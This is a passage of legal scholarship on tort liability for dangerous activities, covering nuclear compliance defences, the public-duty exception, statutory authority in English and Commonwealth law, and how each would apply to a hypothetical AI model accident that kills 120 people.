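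The sisters sued in 2022 for negligence and strict liability, among other claims. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the sisters had not adequately alleged a breach of the federal dose limits. The trial judge refused, and in October 2024 the Eighth Circuit upheld his decision in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation* (2024). The 1988 amendments displace state law only where it conflicts with one particular section, and the defendants could find no mention of dose limits there. The judges also relied on *Silkwood* and on a 1986 statement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it did not regard compliance with its rules as a safe harbour from state claims.

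The Supreme Court asked for the government's views in October 2025. The Justice Department answered the following April that the Eighth Circuit was wrong. It argued that the 1988 amendments replaced state claims with a federal one, and that courts should borrow state law only to fill gaps. Because federal law already sets the permissible level of radiation, the department saw no gap for a state standard to fill. The department also distinguished *Silkwood*, where it said the company had not consistently followed the rules and the exposure was two and a half times the permitted level. The Tenth Circuit, however, had reported that the plutonium in Silkwood's body was only 25% to 50% of the lifetime limit for plutonium workers. The figures probably refer to different limits. If so, parties could still dispute which federal limit applies, even under a rule that makes compliance with that limit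 decisive.

The Eighth Circuit seems to have the better reading of the statute. The Justice Department concedes that the phrase "substantive rules for decision" could literally include standards of care, and Congress knew about *Silkwood* when it limited punitive damages and left ordinary damages alone. The department's stronger point is that it would be odd for Congress to weaken the check on state standards while moving these cases into federal court. Under *Silkwood*, federal law would have displaced a state standard that frustrated federal objectives, while the Eighth Circuit looks only for a conflict with a single section.

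Despite its criticism, the department advised the Supreme Court not to take the case yet, partly because the sisters also allege breaches of the federal limits, so the difference might not affect the outcome. On 18 May 2026 the Court declined to hear the appeal without giving reasons (Nuclear News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination*, 2026). The claims can go ahead, and the defendants can return to the Supreme Court after a final judgment. The National Law Review advises operators that compliance can still protect them in the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, so their exposure to liability now depends on the circuit.

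### A numerical standard for AI models

Suppose Congress directed an agency to set a comparable limit for frontier AI. For example, a model might be lawful only if it tried to disable infrastructure in fewer than one in 10,000 runs of an official test. Suppose also that the model in the test case meets the limit, but the accident still happens.

Under *O'Conner*, the families would have to prove that the model exceeded the limit. They could not, so their negligence and strict liability claims would both fail. Under *Mazzocchio*, state law would apply as usual, and the developer would owe the full amount. If the model had disabled hospitals in both Illinois and Missouri, which belong to different circuits, families in the two states could get different outcomes. Congress could prevent this by stating whether complying with the limit is the developer's whole duty.

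If Congress copied Price-Anderson as well, the developer would probably have to give up any defence based on fault, since an accident this serious resembles an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The families would then not need to prove that the model had exceeded the limit, but they might not recover everything. The original cap of $560 million would cover little more than a third of the $1.5 billion in property damage, before any payment for the deaths.

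An AI standard of this kind would also protect its industry more than a dose limit does. A dose limit applies to the radiation that reaches people, so if a reactor accident exposes a town to dangerous levels, the operator has normally broken the limit by the time anyone is hurt, and victims can still sue. A test before release measures how the model behaved in the laboratory. A developer could pass it honestly and still cause a disaster, and if passing the test were its whole duty, the victims would be left with nothing.

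Congress could avoid this by limiting the harm itself, but that limit would be hard to express as a number. Instruments can measure radiation dose, and regulators can apply the same units to a fuel plant and a contaminated creek. Even so, as Theis found, choosing the limit involved a judgement about acceptable risk. A general-purpose model can cause many kinds of harm, and no common unit covers a failed power grid, a stolen database and help with a weapon. How often it causes harm depends on its instructions, tools and users, so a test samples only a small part of what it might do. A limit that simply prohibited deaths would in effect be strict liability.

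The 10^26 threshold is easy to state because it measures the size of the training computation. It helps identify which developers to regulate, but a model above it may be safe and one below it may be dangerous. Nuclear regulators supplemented their numerical limits with a duty to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable, and an AI agency could similarly require developers to reduce risk below the tested limit wherever practicable. If that duty were part of the standard of care, a developer that had passed the test would still have to defend its precautions before a jury.

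## Activities carried on under a legal duty

Kenneth Roth chose to burn his straw and Kerr-McGee chose to make plutonium fuel, but some defendants are legally required to carry on the dangerous activity. American courts have widely exempted such defendants from strict liability, although a few have refused.

### Who the exception covers

Section 521 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, reproduced in vLex's *Section 16.27 Public Duty* (2016), exempts people from strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity if they carry it on under a duty the law imposes on them as public officers, public employees or common carriers. Section 24(b) of the *Restatement (Third)* drops this list and protects anyone who carries on the activity under a legal obligation, so a private company with no special status can qualify.

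A common carrier is a business that offers to transport goods or passengers for any member of the public who pays. Railways are the usual example. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008) explains that a common carrier must accept, carry and deliver everything customers offer it within the scope of its operating permits, and may not refuse cargo because it is dangerous. Electricity companies with a legal duty to supply power are in a similar position.

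The exception builds on the phrase "for his own purposes" in *Rylands*, which a comment to § 519 of the *Restatement (Second)* repeats. A railway that must accept dynamite arguably serves the public's purposes. It is still liable for negligence if it does not take the care that explosives require.

### Dynamite on the Jersey City waterfront

The leading case concerned a Norwegian sailing ship, the *Ingrid*. On 1 February 1911 she lay at a railway pier in Jersey City, unloading a cargo of bones. On the same pier, workers were unloading dynamite from a railway car, sliding the boxes one at a time down a plank to a small cargo boat. The dynamite exploded, killing all the men handling it and shaking office buildings in lower Manhattan. The *Ingrid*, worth $25,000 before the explosion, sold as a wreck for $4,375.

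The ship's owner sued the railway, the powder company that had shipped the dynamite, and the contractor who was unloading it. Nobody could establish what had set off the dynamite. Any of the three might have been careless, or an outsider might have interfered, so the owner could not prove negligence and relied partly on *Rylands*.

The owner lost. In *Actiesselskabet Ingrid v. Central R* (1914), the Second Circuit observed that American courts had mostly disapproved of *Rylands*, and held that it could not apply to a common carrier in any event. The court thought it would be "an extraordinary doctrine" to oblige a railway to carry dynamite and then make it the insurer of everyone injured in an accident that happened without its negligence. In the court's view, other people had to put up with that danger as an unavoidable part of lawful business.

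The American Law Institute wrote this exception into the first *Restatement* in 1938, and several state courts followed. But *Ingrid* was a poor test of whether a legal duty makes any difference, because the powder company and the unloading contractor had no duty to handle dynamite and they also won. The judges were so sceptical of strict liability that the owner would probably have lost even if the railway had been free to refuse the cargo.

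### The argument from having no choice

The *Ingrid* judges said they could find no adequate reason for making the railway an insurer, but gave little argument. A fuller argument rests on the view that strict liability is meant to give even careful operators a reason to do less of an activity, move it somewhere safer or give it up, because they have to pay for accidents regardless. A carrier that must accept every shipment can do none of these things, so making it strictly liable would cost it money without reducing the amount of dynamite on the railways.

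Whether the carrier had no choice can be a difficult question of fact. In the litigation over the Roseville explosions, described below, the victims argued that carriers had no general duty to accept explosives, and that this railway had no duty to accept these particular bombs. A company also usually chooses to become a common carrier, knowing what the law will require. But the argument's weaker point is its assumption that strict liability serves only to discourage the activity.

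### Bombs, propane and freight rates

On 28 April 1973, boxcars full of bombs that Southern Pacific was carrying for the US Navy began to explode in the railway's yard at Roseville, California. Eighteen cars blew up over about 32 hours. *Railroad train fires and munition explosions* reports 48 injuries, no deaths and about $24 million in property damage. Investigators considered both a fire and an unstable bomb as possible causes, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Accident Investigation Report No. 4187*.

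In *Chavez v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co* (1976), Southern Pacific asked the federal trial court for the Eastern District of California to dismiss the strict liability claims because it had been legally required to carry the bombs. No California appeal court had ruled on the point, so Chief Judge MacBride had to predict what the state's courts would do. He first rejected the idea that official permission was enough to avoid strict liability, because California courts had already imposed it on a licensed fumigator whose gas escaped and on a company testing a rocket motor under an Air Force contract.

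MacBride took the railway's duty more seriously. One reason for strict liability is that, in fairness, a person who deliberately exposes others to an unusual danger should pay for the resulting harm. If that were the only reason, he thought, California might well exempt a carrier, since the public had insisted on the dangerous activity. But California courts also used strict liability to spread losses. A railway can insure itself and charge higher rates, so that the people who benefit from dangerous freight share the cost of its accidents. It can do this "bound or not" by a duty to carry the freight, and its victims are equally defenceless either way. He therefore refused to dismiss the claims.

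The Supreme Court of Iowa adopted his reasoning in *National Steel Service Center v. Gibbons* (1982). In 1975 a Rock Island train carrying eleven tank cars of propane derailed, and four of the cars exploded, causing $443,623 of damage to a steel company's warehouse. The steel company failed to prove negligence at trial, so its claim depended on strict liability. The railway did not deny that carrying propane was abnormally dangerous, but relied on its status as a common carrier.

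Rock Island objected that a regulated railway could not spread the loss, because it could not raise its rates to recover past losses. The judges replied that regulators could allow for the risk of future liability when they set rates. The railway also pointed out that it was bankrupt, while the steel company had insurance for all but $5,000 of the damage. Strict liability would therefore move the loss from an insurer to a bankrupt company. The judges still preferred a general rule, because they expected that carriers could usually bear such losses better than their victims.

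The Iowa court also answered the claim that strict liability cannot influence a carrier that has no right to refuse the cargo. A railway that must accept propane can still develop safer ways of moving it, while the owner of a warehouse beside the track can do very little. The court quoted Richard Posner's economics textbook, which gives the example of railway crossings, where a traveller cannot supervise the selection of the train crew. Posner later became a judge and wrote the opinion refusing strict liability in the Chicago tank-car case. Higher rates to cover the liability should also reduce the traffic, even if the railway accepts every shipment, because shippers can send less propane, make it closer to where people use it or choose another fuel.

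Roberts (1978), in *Common Carriers and Risk Distribution*, had argued that the carrier's duty is a reason to impose liability. The public requires railways to carry dangerous goods because it wants them moved, so the public should pay for the accidents, and the carrier's rates are a convenient way to collect the money. On this view the exception is unnecessary, because the carrier recovers what it pays through its rates.

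The ability to spread a loss cannot be the whole case for strict liability. A careful firm that delivers bricks can also buy insurance and raise its prices, but courts do not hold it strictly liable for every accident. MacBride's opinion covers carriers only because their activity is also unusually dangerous. The two dissenting judges in *Gibbons* objected that the American Law Institute's considered view deserved more weight than one federal trial judge's prediction. According to the Ninth Circuit, most states that have adopted the *Restatement (Second)*'s strict liability rules have also adopted the exceptions.

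I would put most weight on whether the carrier can adjust its price, as the Iowa court's answer depends on it.

 The exception makes more sense where the government both compels the activity and fixes what the defendant may charge.

### Plutonium for the Manhattan Project

The fullest judicial discussion of the exception concerns Hanford, a plutonium plant in south-eastern Washington that the US government built during the Second World War. The Army asked the chemical company DuPont to run it. DuPont refused at first, but the government persisted, and DuPont agreed out of patriotism for a fee of one dollar. Hanford produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. General Electric took over in September 1946, also without profit.

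Separating plutonium from used uranium released iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland. It settled on pastures, and people took it in mainly by drinking milk from cows that grazed there. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so leaving the uranium to cool for longer would have reduced the releases. Project scientists recommended cooling it for 54 to 62 days, but the average at one of the plants in December 1944 was 32.7 days, because the military wanted plutonium quickly. General Electric later asked for longer cooling times, and the Atomic Energy Commission refused.

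A government study later estimated that 88% of the iodine escaped between 1944 and 1946. The public first learned about the large releases in 1990, and more than two thousand residents eventually sued, blaming the releases for cancers and other diseases. The trial judge ruled that the contractors were strictly liable, leaving juries to decide only causation and damages. Six residents went to trial in 2005 as test cases. Two with thyroid cancer won $227,508 and $317,251. Three lost, but the appeal court ordered new trials for them because of errors over expert evidence. The jury could not agree about the sixth, who lost at a second trial.

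The contractors argued on appeal that the releases had stayed within federally authorised levels. The Ninth Circuit accepted that compliance with federal limits could protect a nuclear operator, but found that no such limits existed at the time. The project's scientists had set "tolerance doses" for human exposure, but the court regarded these as internal safety rules without the force of law.

The contractors also invoked the government contractor defence, which broadly protects a private firm that followed the government's specifications. The Supreme Court had given the defence its modern form in June 1988, less than two months before Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act. The appeal judges thought it too new for Congress to have assumed it would apply. They also found it incompatible with the Act, under which the government reimbursed the contractors for what they owed to victims. Letting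 contractors entitled to reimbursement deny liability because they had worked for the government would have defeated Congress's aim of compensating victims.

The judges called the public-duty exception "a close question". Washington's courts had never adopted § 521, and *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), in which a petrol trailer overturned and the burning fuel killed a motorist, seemed to weigh against adopting it. The trial judge had read *Siegler* as imposing strict liability on a common carrier. The appeal judges read it as involving a haulier with no legal obligation to carry the petrol, and predicted that Washington would adopt the exception.

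DuPont and General Electric were not public officers, public employees or common carriers, but they asked the court to treat them like public employees because of the wartime circumstances. The court considered the purpose of § 521 as well as its wording, and concluded that it protects people whom the law requires to do dangerous work and who have little discretion over how to do it. The contractors had no legal duty to operate Hanford, even if they felt a patriotic one. The court added that the government had relied on the contractors' expertise, not the other way round.

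That last remark fits DuPont better than General Electric, which had asked to cool the uranium for longer and had to accept the commission's refusal. But General Electric had agreed to run the plant in the first place. The trial judge in *In Re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (E.D. Wash. 2004) explained why that agreement mattered, borrowing from a Pennsylvania case about blasting for a highway. Public employees have to do the work the government assigns them, and victims might sue them personally because the government is immune, whereas an independent contractor can weigh the risks and negotiate protection before it signs. Both companies had known about the health hazards and had negotiated protection.

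In *Lamb v. Martin Marietta Energy Systems* (1993), a federal court in Kentucky had applied the exception more broadly. It protected a contractor at a nuclear facility because Kentucky law covered activities of public necessity, even when nobody had a legal duty to perform them. The *Restatement (Third)* is closer to the Hanford decision, since § 24(b) also requires a legal obligation. Goetz notes in *Federal Contractor Liability* that the Supreme Court declined to review the Hanford case in 2008.

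### What could oblige an AI developer

An AI developer that supplies a model under a military contract is in much the same position as DuPont. Its contractual duty to perform does not qualify it for the exception. Otherwise, every government contractor would qualify and the Hanford companies would have won. An official's appeal to national security would not create a legal duty either.

Safety statutes do not support a public-duty defence, because they regulate how developers work but do not require anyone to train or release a model. A court might also treat the limits in a developer's safety framework as internal rules, like Hanford's tolerance doses, even where a state requires the developer to publish them.

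The exception protects common carriers because they cannot refuse service. Developers that sell access to the general public look a little like common carriers, but they can generally set terms of use and close the accounts of customers who break them. If a legislature required developers to serve all lawful customers, the developers would have a better claim to the exception, at least for harm involving customers they would otherwise have turned away.

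The Defense Production Act of 1950 could impose a much clearer duty. It allows the President to require companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and to perform them ahead of other work. A valid order to supply an AI model would be an obligation imposed by law under § 24(b). Whether § 521 would apply is less certain, because the order would not make the developer a public employee or a common carrier. The Hanford judges' attention to the purpose of § 521 would help the developer, because the developer, unlike DuPont, would not be free to refuse.

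Section 707 of the Act separately protects a person from damages and penalties for acts or omissions that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Because this is a federal defence, it would apply in Iowa despite *Gibbons*. Its wording is not confined to strict liability, which makes it potentially much broader than the Restatement exceptions.

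The immunity still depends on a link between the harm and the order. If the government orders a developer to supply a model, and the developer carelessly leaves out a safeguard that the order allowed, the victims could argue that their injuries resulted from the carelessness and not from compliance. The developer would reply that the harm resulted at least indirectly from supplying the model, which is the link the statute requires. Its argument would be stronger if the order had required it to remove the safeguard.

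If the government ordered a company to keep making a product it already sold at a profit, the company would lose little freedom but could claim immunity for the ordered production. The fairness argument for protecting people who have no choice would then be weak, even if the words of § 707 applied.

The immunity also does not compensate victims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, sought reimbursement from the government after settling veterans' claims. The Supreme Court held that § 707 provides a defence to liability but does not require the government to reimburse a company that incurs a loss anyway. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, the contractors at Hanford remained liable and the government covered the cost.

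### The test case

If the developer in the test case chose to sell its model to hospitals and power companies, the exception does not apply and it owes the full amount. If a statute instead required it to keep the model running for those customers, the strict liability claim would fail under § 24(b). The families cannot prove carelessness, so they would recover nothing from the developer. A court that followed *Gibbons* would still hold the developer liable, and so might one that kept strictly to the list in § 521. If the duty came from an order under the Defense Production Act, § 707 could defeat the claim in any of these courts.

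The families would have good arguments that the law had not required the activity that caused the accident. The developer chose to train the model and first release it, and the duty to keep supplying it came later. If the court treated training and release as the abnormally dangerous activity, the developer would have carried on that activity freely. The railway in *Ingrid* was in a stronger position, since it had not made the dynamite. The duty would also be irrelevant if the accident began with a copy of the model that the developer had sold to somebody else.

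Whether it is fair to hold the developer liable also depends on the price it can charge. If it could charge the hospitals and power companies enough to cover the risk, the Iowa court's reasoning would apply and making it pay would be largely fair. If the law also fixed a low price, the developer would face a loss of more than $1.5 billion that it could neither avoid nor pass on. Exempting the developer would be fair to it, but the families of 120 people would then bear the losses from a decision the government had made for the public's benefit. A statute that compels supply could avoid both results by copying the Hanford arrangement, keeping the developer liable to the families and requiring the government to reimburse it.

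## Activities authorised by statute in English and Commonwealth law

The American public-duty exception protects people whom the law compels to act. English law and the Commonwealth systems derived from it also protect people whom Parliament has allowed to act, including companies that asked for permission because they expected a profit.

To rely on the defence of statutory authority, the defendant must prove that a statute authorised the activity, expressly or by necessary implication, and that the harm was unavoidable even with all reasonable care. The UK Supreme Court explained in *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd* (2024) that what Parliament has authorised is lawful, so nobody can complain of it, even if it would otherwise be a tort. But the court regards the enjoyment of property and access to a court as fundamental rights, and presumes that Parliament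 does not remove such rights by general or ambiguous words.

Most of the cases concern private nuisance, the tort that protects land against undue interference such as noise, fumes or sewage. English courts now treat the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* as a branch of private nuisance, and statutory authority is a defence to both.

### Railways and the "private loss"

Wilde (2017), in *All the queen's horses*, traces the defence to *R v Pease* (1832), in which the Stockton and Darlington Railway's directors and enginemen were prosecuted because its locomotives frightened horses on a nearby road. The railway's private Act expressly allowed steam locomotives, and the court held that Parliament's approval ruled out liability for frightening the horses.

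To avoid strict liability for fires, a railway needed specific statutory power to run steam locomotives. The Festiniog Railway began with horses and stationary engines, then changed to steam without having its Act amended. When sparks from its engines led to a claim, Mr Justice Blackburn applied the strict rule he had recently formulated in *Rylands*. Most railways had the power, so landowners whose crops or trees burned had to prove negligence. In *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway* (1860), a fire destroyed eight acres of woodland and the owner recovered nothing. The railways also eventually persuaded the courts that a careful company need not always fit spark arresters, which impaired the engines' performance.

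*Hammersmith and City Railway Co v Brand* (1869) concerned vibration from passing trains. The railway legislation compensated owners for damage caused by building a line. Lord Chelmsford and Lord Colonsay held that this did not cover damage caused by running trains on it afterwards, and the statutory power to use locomotives defeated the claim in nuisance, so the Brands had no remedy. In *Transco v Stockport*, Lord Hoffmann described such an owner as suffering "a private loss for the public benefit".

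Baron Bramwell, a judge in several of these disputes, thought this was bad economics as well as unfair. In *Bamford v Turnley* (1862) he argued that trains benefit the public only if they pay their expenses, including the value of any woods they burn down. If a railway would not run a train at the cost of burning its own wood, the public does not gain when the train burns somebody else's. This argument is strong because it accepts that the public interest matters and gives a way to tell whether the railway serves it. But Parliament can choose to subsidise railways at their neighbours' expense, and the Lords in *Brand* thought it had.

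### Powers, duties and nuisance clauses

A statute may give a body a power or a duty. The body must perform a duty, but it can choose whether and how to use a power. The defence is weaker when the power is general. In *Metropolitan Asylum District v Hill* (1881), a public body with a general power to provide hospitals put a smallpox hospital in Hampstead. The House of Lords held that the power did not permit a nuisance there, since the body did not have to build a hospital on that site.

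A defendant is in a better position when a statute imposes a duty rather than only a power. In *Green v Chelsea Waterworks* (1894), a water main burst without negligence and flooded the claimants' premises, but the company was not liable. Later judges attributed the result to the company's duty to keep its mains supplied. In *Dunne v North Western Gas Board* (1964), a gas main cracked without anyone's negligence, and the gas travelled along sewers and exploded. Lord Justice Sellers held that a body under a mandatory obligation is not liable for doing, without negligence, what the statute requires or anything reasonably incidental to it.

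Sellers also relied on public demand for these services, in a passage the Court of Appeal quoted in *Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council v British Gas Plc & Anor* (2001). Gas, water and electricity were close to necessities, so he thought it would be odd to make suppliers pay for unforeseen mishaps when the community and its legislators had asked for the supply. The judges in the Jersey City dynamite case had reasoned similarly. The Iowa court's answer applies here too, since if everyone wants gas, they can share the cost of explosions through their bills.

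The practical effect was still causing complaint in 1972. Hansard (1972) records a Commons debate about an explosion that damaged a telephone exchange and nearby flats, shops and cars, apparently after gas escaped from a fractured main. The Gas Board admitted no liability and left the matter to its insurers, as it usually did. Hansard also records that a month later Lord Stow Hill moved an amendment to put the new gas corporation under an absolute duty to prevent injury and damage from leaks. Parliament later made water companies strictly liable for most damage from their burst mains, whatever the cause, so the Chelsea company's modern successor would normally have to pay.

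Many statutes contain a clause preserving liability for nuisance. If a statute gives a body a power but not a duty to act, such a clause defeats the defence of statutory authority even if the body was not negligent. In *Charing Cross Electricity v London Hydraulic Power* (1914), high-pressure water mains burst and damaged electric cables. The water company was liable because its Act gave it only a power and contained a nuisance clause. In an explosion case reproduced in LawNet's *The Colombo Electric Tramway Company v. The Colombo Gas and Water Company* (2016), the Supreme Court of Ceylon treated it as settled that a gas company subject to such a clause remained liable for nuisance.

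A duty can again change the result. In *Department of Transport v North West Water Authority* (1983), a water main burst beneath a road, and the House of Lords held that a nuisance clause did not make the authority liable for carrying out its duty without negligence. The result depends largely on the statute's wording, however. Victorian sewerage statutes required local authorities to drain their districts without creating a nuisance, so the prohibition limited the duty. When Leeds argued in 1870 that this was impossible, the court replied that the legislation required the court to assume it was possible.

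The Manchester dispute is a modern version of those sewage cases. United Utilities, a privatised company, discharged foul water into the canal from some of its roughly 100 outfalls when its sewers were overloaded. It could have avoided this by investing in better infrastructure. The lower courts had held that the water legislation barred the canal owner from suing in nuisance or trespass unless it proved negligence or deliberate misconduct. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because Parliament had not clearly taken those claims away.

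Parliament can also expressly exclude liability for nuisance. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 prevents landowners from suing over ordinary flights at a reasonable height, including over their noise. But the same section makes the aircraft's owner liable without proof of negligence if the aircraft, or something falling from it, injures people or damages property on the ground.

### The refinery at Milford Haven

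The leading modern case is *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining* (1981). In 1965 Parliament passed a private Act that let Gulf Oil compulsorily buy land near Milford Haven in Wales for a refinery. Villagers later complained of smell, noise and vibration, and Elsie Allen sued in nuisance. No section expressly authorised Gulf to operate a refinery, but four of the five Law Lords thought the Act did so by necessary implication. In their view, Parliament could not have let a company take people's land for a refinery without intending the refinery to run.

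The ruling decided only a preliminary question. As Lord Wilberforce explained, Gulf still had to prove that the nuisance was the inevitable result of putting any refinery on that site, "not, I repeat, the existing refinery, but any refinery", however carefully it was designed and run. If Gulf's plant made more noise or smell than any refinery there inevitably would, the villagers could recover for the excess.

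Courts have disagreed about whether the cost of avoiding harm matters. In *Manchester Corporation v Farnworth* (1930), a case about a power station, Viscount Dunedin judged whether harm was inevitable by what was scientifically possible at the time, with some allowance for practicality and expense. In *Allen*, Lord Edmund-Davies required proof that the nuisance was wholly unavoidable regardless of expense. Wilde prefers Dunedin's test because one that ignored cost could make useful projects unworkable. The UK Supreme Court quoted Dunedin's test in 2024, so cost probably does count. The defence is then close to a negligence test, except that the defendant has to prove it was not careless.

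Lord Keith dissented. He read the Act as giving Gulf powers to acquire land and build associated works, which left the refinery itself in the same position as any other private plant. He would not infer from these powers that the neighbours had lost their rights. Wilde's account gives this reading some support. It describes the Act as dealing largely with land and leaving the design of the plant to ordinary planning procedures, in which environmental protection was not a major concern.

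The Act also contained no general scheme to compensate people for nuisance. English courts treat the lack of such a scheme as an important but not conclusive sign that Parliament did not intend to authorise interference with private rights. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning had proposed a stronger presumption for modern statutes that help private companies. He would have presumed that Parliament did not intend to let these companies damage a neighbour's property without redress, just as it does not normally let them take property without paying. The House of Lords did not adopt this presumption.

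The dissent seems to have the better argument on damages. The majority's inference is a good reason to refuse an injunction, because a court order closing the refinery would have defeated the Act's purpose. But Gulf could have run the refinery while paying damages to the villagers. Immunity from damages was convenient for Gulf, but it is hard to see why it was a *necessary* implication of a power to buy land.

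### Lord Hoffmann's remark about dangerous activities

In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords considered how much of the *Rylands* rule remained. A water pipe serving a block of council flats had leaked unnoticed, and an embankment collapsed, leaving a high-pressure gas main unsupported. Transco spent £93,681 making the main safe and sued the council without alleging that carelessness had caused the leak. It lost because the pipe was ordinary plumbing. The council did not rely on statutory authority, since no statute required or authorised it to build that particular block.

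Lord Hoffmann observed that the rule in *Rylands* does not apply to enterprises authorised by statute, and so "will usually have no application to really high risk activities". The Bradfield reservoir near Sheffield burst in 1864 and killed about 250 people, and the public alarm that followed forms part of the background to *Rylands*. The strict rule applied to the mill owner's reservoir in that case, but it would not have covered the Bradfield reservoir, which was built under statutory powers. Landowners below the dam would have had no remedy without proof of negligence.

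Lord Hobhouse, in the same case, saw nothing wrong with this. In his view, a statute's effect on liability depended on what the statute meant, and it did not undermine the common-law rule where no statute applied. His logic was right, but Hoffmann was describing who ends up with a claim. Promoters of reservoirs, railways and gas networks need long strips of other people's land, so they have usually had to get powers from Parliament, and the exemption came with those powers. Private developers can train a frontier AI model on land they own or rent without any such powers, so Hoffmann's generalisation would not cover them unless a legislature chose to authorise what they do.

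### Permits and planning permission

Defendants without an authorising statute often point to an official permit instead. In *Barr v Biffa Waste Services* (2012), 152 households complained about smells from a landfill site in Hertfordshire. The trial judge held that Biffa's use of its land was reasonable because it had complied with its waste permit and had not been negligent. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Lord Justice Carnwath held that the common law did not have to "march with" a statutory scheme on the same subject, and that the scheme could not reduce private rights unless Parliament had authorised a nuisance expressly or by implication.

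*Coventry v Lawrence* (2014) applied similar reasoning to planning permission. Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields bought a bungalow in Suffolk near a stadium that staged speedway and other motor races, and sued over the noise. The Supreme Court held that planning permission is normally no defence to a nuisance claim, because a planning authority has no power to take away the neighbours' private rights. A judge may still consider the conditions attached to a permission, such as limits on hours or noise, when deciding what is reasonable. A judge may also award damages instead of an injunction because the activity benefits the public. Lord Carnwath allowed for exceptional cases in which a planning decision deliberately changes the character of a whole area.

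Parliament can give a permit greater effect. Under the Planning Act 2008, official consent for a nationally significant infrastructure project provides a defence of statutory authority to nuisance claims, and the Act provides compensation for people who lose their claims as a result. No statute clearly gave Biffa or the stadium this protection.

### Canada and India

The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar position in *Ryan v Victoria* (1999). Jack Ryan was injured when the front tyre of his motorcycle got stuck in the gap beside a rail on a street in Victoria, British Columbia. The gap complied with federal regulations. The railways argued that this met their duty of care and also gave them statutory authority for any nuisance. Mr Justice Major rejected both arguments. Regulations could set the whole standard of care only where they left a company little discretion. These regulations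 set a minimum width, and the railways had chosen a wider gap, so the danger was not an inevitable result of obeying the law.

The Supreme Court of India went further in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), which arose from a leak of oleum gas at a fertiliser company's plant in Delhi in December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster. The court held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous industry has an absolute duty to the community, and must compensate everyone an accident harms. This liability has none of the exceptions to *Rylands*, so statutory authority is no defence.

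Chief Justice Bhagwati also said that if the state allows a company to run a hazardous business for profit, the law must presume that the permission is conditional on the company bearing the cost of accidents as part of its overheads. English courts have sometimes presumed the opposite when a statute was similarly silent about liability, as they did in *Brand*. The Indian court did not order compensation itself but left victims to bring their own claims, and some judges later questioned whether its rule was binding. In 1996 the Supreme Court of India confirmed that it was, and applied it to toxic waste from chemical factories in Rajasthan.

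### Did Parliament weigh the losses?

The usual justification for the English approach is that Parliament has weighed the benefit to the public against the losses to individuals, and that judges should not upset its decision. The evidence that Parliament did so varies greatly from one statute to another.

The argument that Parliament considered the harm when it authorised the activity is weak for the early railways. Wilde thinks it fair to assume that legislators did not anticipate many of the effects of steam, and doubts that Parliament contemplated fires on the scale that followed. The Gulf Oil Act was more recent, but there is little sign that Parliament considered what life beside the refinery would be like for the villagers.

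The evidence is much stronger for HS2, the high-speed railway between London and Birmingham that Parliament authorised in 2017. Its environmental statement ran to some 50,000 pages. A House of Commons committee sat for 160 days and heard evidence from about 1,600 petitioners, some of whom reached settlements with the promoters. The government also set up a compensation scheme that goes well beyond the statutory minimum. Wilde nevertheless found gaps, because the environmental statement is not part of the Act and somebody living just outside the compensation boundary may suffer as much as a neighbour inside it. He therefore argues that the courts should closely examine any claim that a particular harm was inevitable.

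Compensation provisions are a useful test because they show whether legislators considered the people who would lose. In *Brand*, Parliament had compensated owners for damage from building the railway but not from running trains, and the Lords inferred that owners must bear the loss caused by running them. It was at least as likely that nobody in Parliament had thought about vibration. The Land Compensation Act 1973 eventually filled much of this gap by compensating owners whose land loses value because of noise, vibration or similar effects from public works.

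Accidents are harder to weigh in advance than noise. A railway's neighbours know who they are, can estimate what they will lose and can petition before the line opens, but nobody knows who will live near a gas pipe that explodes. Although legislators might reasonably decide that a gas network is worth the occasional explosion, that decision, as with field burning in Oregon, does not settle who should pay when one happens.

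### The test case

In England, the families of the 120 people who died in the test case could not rely on the *Rylands* rule, even if the developer had no statutory authority. *Transco* confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and does not cover death or personal injury. The owners of damaged property might have a claim if they could show an escape from the developer's land. To compare the two kinds of authorisation, suppose that a legislature has extended strict liability to deaths and said nothing about defences.

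If an Act names a national AI project and authorises a company to train its model and supply it to hospitals and power companies, the company can prove that Parliament authorised the activity. Whether it can establish the rest of the defence depends on whether the court follows *Allen* or *Dunne*. Under *Allen*, it would have to show that any such project, however carefully run, would have caused this kind of harm. That would be very difficult, because Parliament presumably expected the model to help hospitals without disabling them. Under *Dunne*, the company would have a defence if it had not been negligent. A court might prefer that approach for a single accident, especially if the Act obliged the company to supply the model.

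The burden of proof could then decide the case. The families cannot prove that the company was careless, but the company may not be able to prove that it was careful. If nobody can explain why the model attacked the hospitals, a court that puts the burden on the defendant, as in *Farnworth* and *Allen*, should reject the defence.

A general licence to release models would help the developer much less. As with the waste permit in *Barr*, the regulator would have allowed the developer to operate but would have no power to remove anyone's right to compensation. A developer that passed the required tests would also have made many of its own choices about training and safeguards, as the Canadian railways did about the width of their gap. It would therefore owe full compensation, as it would under the Oregon courts' reasoning, unless the licensing statute gave the licence the same effect as consent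 under the Planning Act. An Indian court would hold the licensed developer liable, and *Mehta* would support the same result for the national project unless its Act clearly excluded the claims.

A legislature could authorise a national AI project and still require compensation for its victims. The aviation statute is a good model because it excuses the ordinary disturbance that flying makes unavoidable but keeps strict liability for crashes. A similar AI Act could prevent neighbours from stopping the project over data centre noise, but require the company to pay if the model disabled a hospital.

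## Dangerous programmes run by the government itself

Governments also run dangerous activities with their own staff. The United States has tested atomic bombs, commissioned huge quantities of explosive fertiliser and flown supersonic aircraft over people's homes. Because of sovereign immunity, anyone injured by such a programme can sue the United States only under a law in which it has agreed to be sued.

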